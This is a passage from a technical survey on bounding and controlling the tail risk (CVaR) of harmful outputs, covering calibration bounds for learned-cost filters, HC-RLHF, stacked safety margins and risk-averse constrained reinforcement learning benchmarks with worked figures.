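If $\varepsilon$ is at least $\alpha$, every cost in the tail is set to the maximum, $M$, and the ratings have no influence. Getting a result below $M$ requires more than $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\alpha^2)$ labels. At 95% confidence, this is about 184 for $\alpha = 0.1$, 18,400 for $\alpha = 0.01$ and 1.8 million for $\alpha = 0.001$. (A one-sided version of the inequality reduces 18,400 to 15,000.) In the filtering method, each label requires rating up to 32 answers to a prompt, so $\alpha = 0.01$ could require almost 600,000 ratings.

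The formula also explains why this bound became more cautious in the experiments. With 6,000 calibration prompts, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0175, which puts 3.5% of the tail at the maximum when $\alpha = 0.5$ and 17.5% when $\alpha = 0.1$.

The bound becomes informative above 18,400 labels, but it needs more labels to be useful. The next table applies three upper bounds to the running example, where the true CVaR is 10 and the maximum cost is 1,000. It assumes that each sample contains exactly the expected number of harms. The counting bound extends the rule of three to samples that contain harms, and the normal bound is the one in Chen and colleagues' main method.

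| Rated requests | Harms | DKW bound | Counting bound | Normal bound | How often the normal bound holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 47 | 26 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 439 | 17 | 15 | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 146 | 11.8 | 11.6 | 94% |

The DKW bound is so loose because it allows the same error everywhere in the distribution, although the share of very rare outcomes varies much less between samples. Chen and colleagues also tested a bound based on the Berk–Jones statistic, which allows less error at the extremes. But it still covers every distortion measure at once, which an operator using only one measure doesn't need.

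Another way to tighten the bound is to use the fact that a small CVaR is easier to estimate. For costs between 0 and 1, *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) proves a limit on the underestimate whose leading term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{12\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\,\ln(1/\delta)}{5\,\alpha n}}.$$

With a million requests in the running example, the full limit at 95% confidence is 3.1, compared with 136 for DKW. But the formula for the full limit includes the true CVaR, so an operator can't calculate the limit from the data alone.

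### Exact guarantees for small samples

*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that is valid for small samples and fairly tight. The $n$ calibration costs, once sorted, divide the cost scale into $n+1$ intervals. If future costs come from the same distribution as the calibration costs and no two costs are equal, every allocation of $m$ future costs to the intervals is equally likely. The method draws many allocations at random, moves each future cost to the top of its interval, and computes the CVaR for each draw. The bound is the value that 90% of the draws don't exceed. A modified version allows equal costs.

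Their tests used classifiers that list, for example, the objects in a photo, with the share of missed objects as the cost. The limit on CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ was 0.4, and there were 200 calibration cases, 500 test cases and 1,000 repetitions. The middle columns give the range over three tasks, and the last column is for photos:

| Method | Runs within the limit (target 90%) | Average distance from the limit | Objects listed per photo |
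|---|---|---|---|
| Berk–Jones | 100% | 0.32–0.34 | 6.8 |
| Normal approximation | 84% | – | – |
| Shi and colleagues | 92.5–95.9% | 0.08–0.14 | 3.3 |

With Berk–Jones, the actual CVaR was less than a fifth of the limit, but the classifier had to list twice as many objects. The test is somewhat unfair to the normal approximation. The approximation's guarantee concerns the whole population, but Shi and colleagues checked it against samples of 500, which vary by chance. Even a perfect normal bound would pass such a check only about 86% of the time. Their variance formula, as printed, also ignores the spread of the ratings.

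For rare harms, a better bound can't replace missing data. If 10,000 ratings are all 0, the top interval runs from 0 to the maximum cost, and at 95% confidence it can contain up to three in 10,000 future requests. So for a large number of future requests, the method gives a CVaR bound of 30, the same as the rule of three.

Some methods give a weaker guarantee. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) limits the expected CVaR, averaged over possible calibration samples, instead of limiting the CVaR with high probability. Shi and colleagues also offer a version of this, which produced average CVaRs between 0.37 and 0.39 for a limit of 0.4. A procedure meets such a guarantee even if half of all calibration samples lead to a CVaR of 0 and the other half to twice the limit.

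Operators can also combine a small set of human labels with a large set of model scores. *QuEst* (2025) uses both to estimate quantile-based measures such as CVaR. The labels correct the model's errors, and the scores reduce the noise in the estimate. The scores reduce the number of labels needed only if the model can detect the harms.

### A confidence bound on the average cost

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* introduces a method called HC-RLHF, which builds a margin into training and then checks the result. The aim is to keep the average learned cost at or below a limit $\tau$. During training, the policy has to satisfy

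$$\text{mean} + K \times \text{standard deviation} \;\le\; \tau, \qquad K = \frac{4t_B}{\sqrt{B}} + \frac{2t_n}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $n$ is the number of held-out prompts, and $t_B$ and $t_n$ are quantiles of Student's t-distribution, about 1.28 for large samples at 90% confidence. The trained model then answers the held-out prompts. If the mean cost plus $t_n/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations is above the limit, the method returns no model.

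The factors 4 and 2 are empirical choices that make training stricter than the test. If they are too large, the model becomes somewhat less helpful, and if they are too small, it fails the test more often. The guarantee comes from the test alone, so it doesn't depend on these factors.

In 30 trials with 1,000 training prompts each and an allowed failure rate of 10%, every model passed the test and none turned out to be unsafe. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. In another experiment, ordinary Safe RLHF exceeded the limit when $\tau$ was −9 or −12 but not when it was 0, −4 or −7. HC-RLHF met all five limits in one run each. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of comparisons and more harmful in 29%.

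"Unsafe" here means only that the average learned cost is over the limit, so safe answers can offset harmful ones, as in Safe RLHF. A policy with a learned cost of −5 on 99.5% of answers and 100 on the rest would easily pass a test with $\tau = 0$ on 4,000 held-out prompts, although its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ is 47.5. HC-RLHF also leaves out the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses, so a cost of 0 has no fixed meaning. The 10% bound applies to a single test. If ten unsafe models are each tested on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passes is up to 65%.

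### Margins that multiply

Suppose an operator raises all costs by 60% because the models in an ensemble disagree, adds another 25% for sampling error, and halves the budget to be safe. Together, these steps make the rule $1.6 \times 1.25 \times 2 = 4$ times as strict as intended, even though each seems moderate. A system with an estimated CVaR of 10 before the increases would need a budget of 40 before the halving.

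Regulators of health risks have long known this problem. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, describes how multiplying several cautious inputs gives a result far more cautious than any of them. If three independent factors have equally wide lognormal distributions and an analyst takes the 95th percentile of each, the product is at the 99.8th percentile. Treating the operator's three margins the same way, as 95% allowances for independent errors, a joint 95% allowance would be a factor of 2.4 instead of 4:

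$$\exp\sqrt{(\ln 1.6)^2 + (\ln 1.25)^2 + (\ln 2)^2} \approx 2.4.$$

*The Perils of Prudence*, by Nichols and Zeckhauser, criticises agencies for preferring the assumptions that give the higher risk even when these are much less likely to be accurate. This practice can reverse an AI operator's choice between two systems if one system's risk estimate happens to include more conservative margins than the other's.

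Multiplying uncertainty factors together isn't always excessive. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* notes that the objection to multiplying them assumes each factor is a worst case. If the factors are too small or the errors tend to occur together, the product may be about right. One can simulate the combined error instead, but the result then depends on the assumed distributions.

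It is easier to avoid stacking when every margin has a stated purpose. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, on food safety in the EU, warns that it can be hard to establish which sources of uncertainty a conventional safety factor includes. For a learned cost, the division could look like this:

| Source of error | Where to allow for it |
|---|---|
| Bad luck in outcomes | Tail mass α |
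| Errors in the learned cost | Human ratings in calibration, or an ensemble margin if there are none |
| Too few ratings | Confidence bound |
| Choosing the best of many versions | Fresh test of the chosen version |
| Changes in users | Allowance for the change, or new ratings |

The budget then only has to reflect how much harm is acceptable. An operator who calibrates on human ratings can drop the 60% margin, because the ratings already correct the machine score. The operator also has no reason to halve the budget, so only the 25% margin for sampling error remains. No margin in the table covers harm that the raters overlook.

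### Choosing the tail mass

For a single rare harm, only the product of $\alpha$ and the budget $d$ matters. A harm of cost $N$ and probability $p$ below $\alpha$ is within the budget if $Np \le \alpha d$, so $\alpha = 0.01$ with a budget of 1 gives the same rule as $\alpha = 0.001$ with a budget of 10.

The choice of tail mass $\alpha$ matters when the tail contains both rare harms and more common nuisances. Suppose that, besides the harm in the running example, another 1% of requests cause a nuisance of cost 5. The nuisance accounts for a third of the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ but only 4% at $\alpha = 0.001$. An operator who wants the measure to mainly reflect severe harms should therefore choose a tail mass well below the frequency of nuisances.

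The number of requests can also suggest a value. The highest cost among $N$ requests is at most $t$ plus the sum of all the excesses over $t$, for any $t$. Taking expectations gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C_1,\dots,C_N)\big] \;\le\; \min_t\big\{t + N\,\mathbb{E}[(C-t)_+]\big\} = \mathrm{CVaR}_{1/N}(C).$$

Setting $\alpha = 1/N$ thus limits the expected cost of the worst of $N$ requests. In the running example with 1,000 requests, that expected cost is 95 and the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.001$ is 100.

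For a service with billions of requests, this rule gives an $\alpha$ too small to calibrate. A practical alternative is to calibrate at the smallest tail mass the ratings support and extrapolate from there. If costs are never negative, dividing the tail mass by ten raises the CVaR at most tenfold. A calibrated CVaR limit of 1 at $\alpha = 0.01$ therefore guarantees a CVaR of at most 10 at 0.001 and 100 at 0.0001.

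### When the policy or the users change

A calibrated threshold applies only to the model whose answers people rated. Suppose that after calibration to a budget of 1, one answer in 100,000 is harmful and still passes the filter. If further training rewards answers for passing, such answers could become a hundred times more common with a KL divergence of only 0.004 from the rated model, and the CVaR would rise to 100. The operator therefore needs new ratings after each update.

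Changes in users are harder to notice. HC-RLHF's developers mention that harmful prompts may become more common and that people may rephrase requests to evade detection. If the operator knows how much the frequency of each kind of prompt has changed, they can correct for the change by reweighting the calibration data, as Chen and colleagues suggest.

Without that knowledge, a limit on how much the cost distribution changes still gives a bound on CVaR. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) and *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) derive such bounds. The upper bound has the same form as the DKW formula, with $\varepsilon$ now including the largest possible shift in the share of costs below any level. In the running example, a shift of 0.001 raises the bound at $\alpha = 0.01$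 from 10 to 110, even with unlimited data on the old users. A shift of 0.01 raises it to the maximum of 1,000.

The remaining option is to keep adjusting the filter. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, update it after every request. If $R_t$ is the true cost of request $t$ and $c_t$ is the current estimate of the VaR, the next threshold is

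$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t - \gamma\Big(c_t + \frac{1}{\alpha}(R_t - c_t)_+ - d\Big),$$

where $\gamma$ is a step size. The filter becomes stricter after a costly answer and slowly relaxes otherwise, while a second rule updates $c_t$. For any sequence of bounded costs, even one chosen by an adversary, the CVaR of the costs incurred so far exceeds $d$ by at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ requests.

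With simulated ratings, $\alpha = 0.15$ and a target of 0.1, this method kept CVaR close to the target even as answers became steadily more toxic. A fixed threshold, calibrated on the first 1,000 requests, kept CVaR far below the target. But the constant grows quickly as the tail shrinks. On a cost scale from 0 to 1, the main term of the guarantee falls to 0.1 after about 19,000 requests at $\alpha = 0.15$, but only after 650 million at $\alpha = 0.01$. The method also needs the true cost of every answer, and it reacts to a new kind of harm only after it occurs.

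## Do tail-aware methods make learned policies safer in experiments?

The online filter needs the true cost of every answer, and most experiments on risk-averse reinforcement learning give the agent exactly that. After each step the simulator reports a cost, for instance 1 if a robot is inside a hazard or over a speed limit. The agent only has to learn how much cost its actions will lead to later. These benchmarks therefore measure errors in the cost critic and in the training of the policy. They don't measure ignorance of what is harmful, so they test tail-aware methods under favourable conditions. (A simulator could hide the true cost during training and use it only for scoring, as Xu and Liu did when their agent had to infer a constraint from experts. None of the studies below does so.)

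### Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic

A common way to enforce a budget is to multiply the cost by an adjustable weight and subtract it from the reward. The weight rises while the estimated cost is over the budget and falls while it is under. SAC-Lagrangian does this for the mean cost. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience and encourages some randomness in its actions.

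*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) uses a two-step task to show what a mean constraint permits. At each step the agent can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay put, for no reward or cost. With a budget of 1.95, a policy that moves with 90% probability at each step satisfies the constraint because its mean cost is 1.8. But in 81% of episodes its cost is 2, which exceeds the budget.

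Their algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), predicts both the mean $Q$ and the variance $V$ of the discounted cost still to come. The variance has its own bootstrapped target:

$$V(s,a) = c^2 + 2\gamma c\,\mathbb{E}[Q'] + \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[V' + Q'^2\big] - Q(s,a)^2,$$

where $Q'$ and $V'$ are the predictions for the next state and action. The first three terms give the expected square of the total, and the last subtracts the square of its mean. WCSAC then treats the total as normally distributed, which gives

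$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx Q + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V},$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. At $\alpha = 0.1$ this is the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. The weight on cost rises when this figure exceeds the budget.

Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal past fixed hazards, with a budget of 15. They trained each method three times and ran each final policy for 100 episodes:

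| Method | Mean cost | Average cost of the worst 10% | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian met the mean budget, but its tail was more than twice as bad as with no constraint at all. Nearly all of its cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. WCSAC at $\alpha = 0.1$ was the only version to bring that tenth under 15, and it had the lowest return in the table. (A random policy scored −20.1, so the loss was small on that scale.)

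It is less clear how much of this is due to the tail measure. At $\alpha = 0.9$, WCSAC adds only 0.2 standard deviations to the mean, so it is nearly risk-neutral, yet its tail was already less than a quarter of SAC-Lagrangian's. With three training runs per method, some of that gap may be due to chance.

The normal distribution poorly describes a cost that is usually zero. In the running example, the cost has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 10. The formula is too cautious at $\alpha = 0.01$, where it gives a CVaR of 26.8 and the true value is 10, and much too lenient at $\alpha = 0.0001$, where it gives 39.7 and the true value is 1,000. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, checked the normality assumption on their own trained policies. In one task, policies broke the cost limit two million times as often as a normal distribution with the same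 mean and variance would predict, and in another 30,000 times as often.

WCSAC would not limit the CVaR of whole episodes even with a perfect critic. It adjusts its weight using an average of the CVaRs predicted at many separate states, and this average can be lower than the CVaR of the pooled costs.

### Measuring the tail of whole episodes

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the episode tail directly, in a study from October 2026. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks, with a budget of 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps. After training, they ran each policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten most costly. They began with five standard algorithms that constrain the mean. On PointGoal1, where a robot has to reach goals among hazards, the results were:

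| Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Worst 10% | Worst 10% ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |

On two harder navigation tasks, the worst tenth had costs between 9.8 and 18.2 times the budget. Only CPO met the mean constraint in this comparison, so the paper's title fits only that policy. For the other policies, the mean cost would have shown a violation but not its size.

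Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter constraint, in 38 training runs on PointGoal1 and a button-pressing task:

- A critic predicts whether the robot can still avoid violations. Where it can, the policy pursues reward, and elsewhere it only tries to reduce violations.
- The policy sees how much of its budget is left, and a penalty replaces the reward once the budget is spent.
- The weight on cost responds to the tail of the ten most recent training episodes. (At $\alpha = 0.1$, that is the single worst one.)
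- A critic predicts 32 quantiles of the future cost, and the policy pays a penalty based on the highest of them.

All four failed in the same way. As the constraint tightened, the return fell towards zero, while the cost in the worst tenth of episodes on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. A robot that achieves nothing can still be unsafe, since it may stop inside a hazard and incur a cost at every step. Tetteh and Fleming did find that the episodes with the highest costs accumulated violations over much of their length. They suggest that the hazards lie where the robot needs to go, so any penalty that discourages it from entering them also discourages it from doing the task.

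In locomotion tasks, where a simulated body has to run without breaking a speed limit, the tail was much easier to control. Tetteh and Fleming's own method, OQ-SAC, penalises the average of the highest quarter of predicted quantiles and explores optimistically, in a way described below. Each cell gives the return, then the average cost of the worst 10%:

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
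|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 | 2,909 / 6.1 | 171 / 15 |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8 | 551 / 54 |

OQ-SAC met the tail budget in every training run except one of the five on Walker2d. But the tail measure did not explain this, because a version that penalised the mean of the predicted quantiles was also safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried it. That version also had a higher return than OQ-SAC on Hopper, at 1,246.

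Lowering SAC-Lagrangian's mean budget from 25 to 10 or 5 also produced a safe tail on both tasks, in one run per setting. If a cost is never negative, a low enough mean always controls its tail. For example, at $\alpha = 0.1$, a mean of 2.5 guarantees a CVaR of at most 25.

### When can a policy control its tail?

Tetteh and Fleming propose that a policy can control its tail if it often produces episodes that are both safe and high in return. OQ-SAC stayed within budget in all 200 HalfCheetah episodes, with a median return of 2,931. On PointButton1, only 7% of its episodes were both safe and high in return. On PointGoal2, safe episodes had almost no return.

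Part of this explanation is true by definition. If more than 10% of episodes exceed the budget, then the worst 10% all exceed it, and so does their average. The useful part is the question of whether safe episodes can also have high returns. To investigate it, Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run each:

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Worst 10% |
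|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

With two hazards, 94 episodes were within budget, but the tail was still unsafe. The ten worst episodes had an average cost of 116.2, so the six over budget must have averaged at least 177. No setting was safe, and a single run per setting can't separate the effect of the hazards from chance. In the larger comparison, the tail was controllable in every locomotion task and in no navigation task, so any other difference between the two groups could explain the result. One possibility is that a running robot sets its own speed, whereas a navigating robot has to cope with a new layout in every episode.

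Most results rest on three training runs, and each tail estimate on ten episodes. Such small samples hardly weaken the findings of costs many times over the budget, but they make the successes less certain. By the rule of three, 100 episodes without any cost are compatible with costs in up to 3% of all episodes. If each of those reached the maximum of 1,000, the CVaR would be 300 instead of 0. High-cost episodes are plausible on HalfCheetah, where a policy trained with SAC-Lagrangian had a cost above 250 in 85 of 200 episodes.

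### When caution prevents learning

An agent that avoids an action collects no evidence about it. Suppose an action has a true cost of 4, the limit is 5, and the critic predicts 8. The agent avoids the action, so the prediction stays at 8 however long training lasts. If the critic had instead predicted 2 for an action with a true cost of 20, the agent would have taken it, and the observed cost would soon have corrected the prediction. Errors that make an action look dangerous therefore tend to last longer than errors that make it look safe.

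McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem in a maze with two routes to a goal. The long route always costs 4. The short one costs 2, or 20 when a guard is present, which the agent can't see in advance. With a limit of 5 and a guard in 10% or 15% of episodes, the short route's mean cost is 3.8 or 4.7, so a mean constraint allows it. Its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ is 20, so a risk-averse agent should take the long route. The share of ten training runs that ended with the long route was:

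| Guard present in | SAC-Lagrangian | WCSAC | Optimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of episodes | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 10% of episodes | 0% | 30% | 80% |

SAC-Lagrangian took the short route, as expected. When WCSAC failed, it took neither route and never reached the goal. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to an overestimate of the long route's cost.

Their remedy, ORAC, uses one policy for collecting data and another for deployment. An ensemble of critics estimates the reward and the CVaR of the cost. For exploration, ORAC raises the reward estimate and lowers the cost estimate, each by a multiple of the critics' disagreement. It then shifts each action a limited distance in the direction that most improves the balance between these optimistic estimates. The deployment policy trains on the collected data with the usual risk-averse objective, which leaves out the optimistic adjustments.

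Noise in the cost critic is a less promising source of exploration. When Keswani and colleagues trained their cost critic with the noisy updates they use for the reward critics, the CVaR estimates were inaccurate and the policy violated its constraints.

Optimism also makes training riskier, because the agent visits uncertain places that may turn out to be harmful. McCarthy and colleagues say that ORAC aims for safety at deployment and doesn't guarantee it before then. No exploration rule can avoid this risk without further assumptions. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) gives the example of two actions, one with unlimited benefit and one with unlimited harm, where an agent can only guess which is which. It therefore assumes that the agent always has a safe action to fall back on. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses a cautious policy from past data or a simulator as its fallback,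 and otherwise explores optimistically with a learned model of the environment.

On two Safety-Gymnasium tasks, ORAC and WCSAC both had much better cost tails than SAC-Lagrangian, and ORAC did slightly better than WCSAC. On PointGoal1 with a budget of 10, the average cost of the worst 25% of episodes was 31.0 for SAC-Lagrangian, 10.6 for WCSAC and 10.0 for ORAC. Returns were only slightly lower, at 32.1 for WCSAC and 32.8 for ORAC, compared with 35.1 for SAC-Lagrangian.

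This result makes Tetteh and Fleming's failures on the same task seem less conclusive. ORAC's worst quarter of episodes had an average cost of 10.0, so its worst tenth could have averaged at most 25. That is 2.5 times the budget, compared with at least 4.4 times in Tetteh and Fleming's later study. Both studies allowed the same cost per step, but McCarthy and colleagues trained for five million steps instead of one million, ended episodes after 400 steps, and made each step cover more simulated time. The longer training or the easier simulation may explain the difference.

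### Adjusting caution during training

Another way to avoid excessive caution is to apply it only where the agent's knowledge is poor, and to relax it as long as the real costs allow. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, did this for an agent that learns a model of the environment and plans with it. Their method, CAP, replaces the predicted cost with

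$$c(s,a) + \kappa\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ measures uncertainty about what happens next. In a small grid, $u$ shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. In larger tasks, it comes from an ensemble of models. After each episode, CAP updates the scale by

$$\kappa \leftarrow \kappa + \eta\,(\text{actual cost} - \text{limit}),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Overspending makes the agent more cautious and underspending less so. Ma and colleagues also derive a fixed penalty that would keep every policy during training within the limit with high probability, but it is so large that sometimes no policy qualifies.

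In 100 random grids, the adaptive version never broke the limit during training and came close to the best possible return. Fixed values of $\kappa$ were too weak for some grids and too strong for others. On a HalfCheetah task with a speed limit, CAP broke the constraint in 1.7 of 100 training episodes. PPO-Lagrangian ended with about the same return and cost, but it took 1,000 episodes, and 108 of them broke the constraint. In a racing game where the car must never skid, CAP broke the constraint in about 93 of 200 episodes, and a fixed scale of 10 stopped the agent from learning to drive.

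CAP limits the mean cost, so $\kappa$ can settle at any value where the average cost meets the limit, regardless of the tail. CAP also depends on accurate cost feedback. If a learned cost scored a harm as 0, each harmful episode would count as below the limit and make the agent less cautious.

*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the critic. An earlier method, the conservative safety critic, raises predicted costs for actions outside the data. This can make so much of the environment look dangerous that the policy gets no useful direction. The paper's Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) raises predictions mainly where small changes in the training data would alter the critic most, and doubles the effect where the predicted cost is above average. For the most uncertain cases, it then trains the critic on an average of the costs of similar, better-known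 cases.

They report about 40% fewer safety violations, but the comparison behind this figure is with DDPG, an algorithm that ignores safety. On the CarButton1 task, with a budget of 5, the results were:

| Method | Training return | Training cost | Cost after training | Test runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, no safety | 6.20 | 9.50 | 71.4 | 90% |
| Standard safety critic | 5.12 | 5.96 | 0 | 50% |
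| Conservative safety critic | 5.48 | 5.57 | 7.9 | 70% |
| USC | 6.38 | 6.02 | 15.9 | 100% |

USC had a higher return and success rate than the other critics here, but not a lower cost. After training, it exceeded its cost budget on four of six tasks, though with ten test runs per task, one bad run could account for much of the excess. All these costs are means, and a tail estimate from the worst 10% of ten runs would depend on a single run.

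USC's predictions did match the true layout of hazards better. In one navigation task, its error in predicting how cost changes from place to place was 83% lower than the standard critic's. But filling gaps with the costs of neighbouring cases assumes that similar actions have similar costs, so the critic could miss a small hazard surrounded by safe ground.

*BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) penalizes the policy for disagreement among five cost critics. Hou and colleagues derive the penalty from an option-pricing formula, but it reduces to a constant times the standard deviation of the critics' predictions. In 175 training runs with an artificial cost that occasionally spikes, no other method had both a higher return and a lower CVaR than BCPPO on any task. This is a weak result, because having either the highest return or the lowest CVaR is enough to achieve it. BCPPO matched or beat every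 alternative on both measures in only one of five tasks. Hou and colleagues state that the critics' disagreement is not a tail probability and guarantees nothing about safety.

### Using the mean and variance without assuming a normal distribution

Tangri and Calliess limit the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a limit $\ell$, which is a VaR constraint. Their method, Canary, uses only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost, as WCSAC does, but it allows for the worst distribution that has them. Cantelli's inequality states that

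$$P(C \ge \mu + x) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + x^2} \quad\text{for } x > 0.$$

Setting $x = \ell - \mu$ and requiring the right side to be at most $\alpha$ gives the constraint

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}} \le \ell.$$

At their setting of $\alpha = 0.02$, the limit has to be seven standard deviations above the mean. The left side is also an upper bound on CVaR. In the running example, this bound is 99.6 at $\alpha = 0.01$, which is ten times too high. At $\alpha = 0.0001$ it is 1,000, which is exactly right, and no distribution with the same mean and variance has a higher CVaR at that level.

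To learn the variance, Canary tracks the cost so far, $y_t$. The square of the undiscounted total cost is the sum over steps of $c_t^2 + 2y_tc_t$, so a critic can predict it like any other cumulative cost. The estimate uses every episode with a cost, not just the worst 2%, so it is less noisy than an estimate of CVaR or a count of overruns.

Tangri and Calliess trained each method 30 times on three tasks. Each cell gives the share of episodes over the limit in the second half of training, then the return:

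| Method | Walking on a battery | Navigation | Icy grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% / 81 | 1.1% / 4.0 | 1.6% / 0.67 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% / 123 | 1.5% / 6.4 | 2.0% / 0.93 |
| CPPO, also with CVaR | 4.8% / 48 | 4.5% / 7.3 | 35.4% / 1.00 |
| CPO, counting overruns | 3.0% / 203 | 6.0% / 12.1 | 4.1% / 0.96 |
| PPO, no constraint | 69.4% / 1,321 | 51.2% / 69.0 | 30.8% / 1.00 |

Canary was the only method whose average was under 2% on all three tasks. It met the limit in every run on the first task and in 87% of runs on the others. However, its performance dropped severely, and in navigation it kept only 6% of the unconstrained return.

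Canary's guarantee did not explain this record, because every run on the first two tasks ended with its constraint unmet. The constraint required the limit to be seven standard deviations above the mean, but it was typically 6.1 above on the first task and 5.0 on the second. The policies stayed under 2% because the real distributions were milder than the worst case. The advantage in noise also disappears when costs are rare. Walking uses some battery power in every episode, but if only one episode in 10,000 has any cost, a batch of 1,000 will usually show a mean and variance of 0.

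### Comparing the results

The studies agree that limiting the mean can leave a severe tail, and several found that a tail constraint reduces it, usually with some loss of return. They don't support a ranking of the methods, because even the navigation experiments measured different things:

| Study | Quantity limited or tested | Tail mass | Budget or limit | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
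| Yang and colleagues | CVaR | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 15 | 3 |
| Tetteh and Fleming | CVaR | 0.1 | 25 | mostly 3 |
| McCarthy and colleagues | CVaR | 0.25, 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Tangri and Calliess | Chance of exceeding the limit | 0.02 | 100 | 30 |
| Bethell and colleagues | Mean cost | none | 1 or 5 | 5 |

Implementations that share a name can also use different methods. WCSAC met its tail budget in the original experiment, but in Tetteh and Fleming's version, the worst tenth on Hopper had a cost of 180 against a budget of 25. That version kept the normal distribution but used a fixed weight on cost instead of an adaptive one. For Safety-Gymnasium, McCarthy and colleagues replaced the normal distribution with predicted quantiles and found that the result depended on how they computed CVaR from those quantiles. On PointGoal1 with a budget of 10, CVaR at 0.5 was 14.3 with one calculation and 9.0 with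 the other.

The most informative test of a tail-aware method would compare its return with that of a mean constraint whose budget is low enough to make the tail equally safe. Tetteh and Fleming come closest to this test, and their results are mixed. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC returned 2,868 and SAC-Lagrangian with a lower budget returned 1,693. On Hopper, OQ-SAC returned 877, SAC-Lagrangian 1,000 and PPO-Lagrangian 1,319. Each lower-budget figure comes from a single training run.
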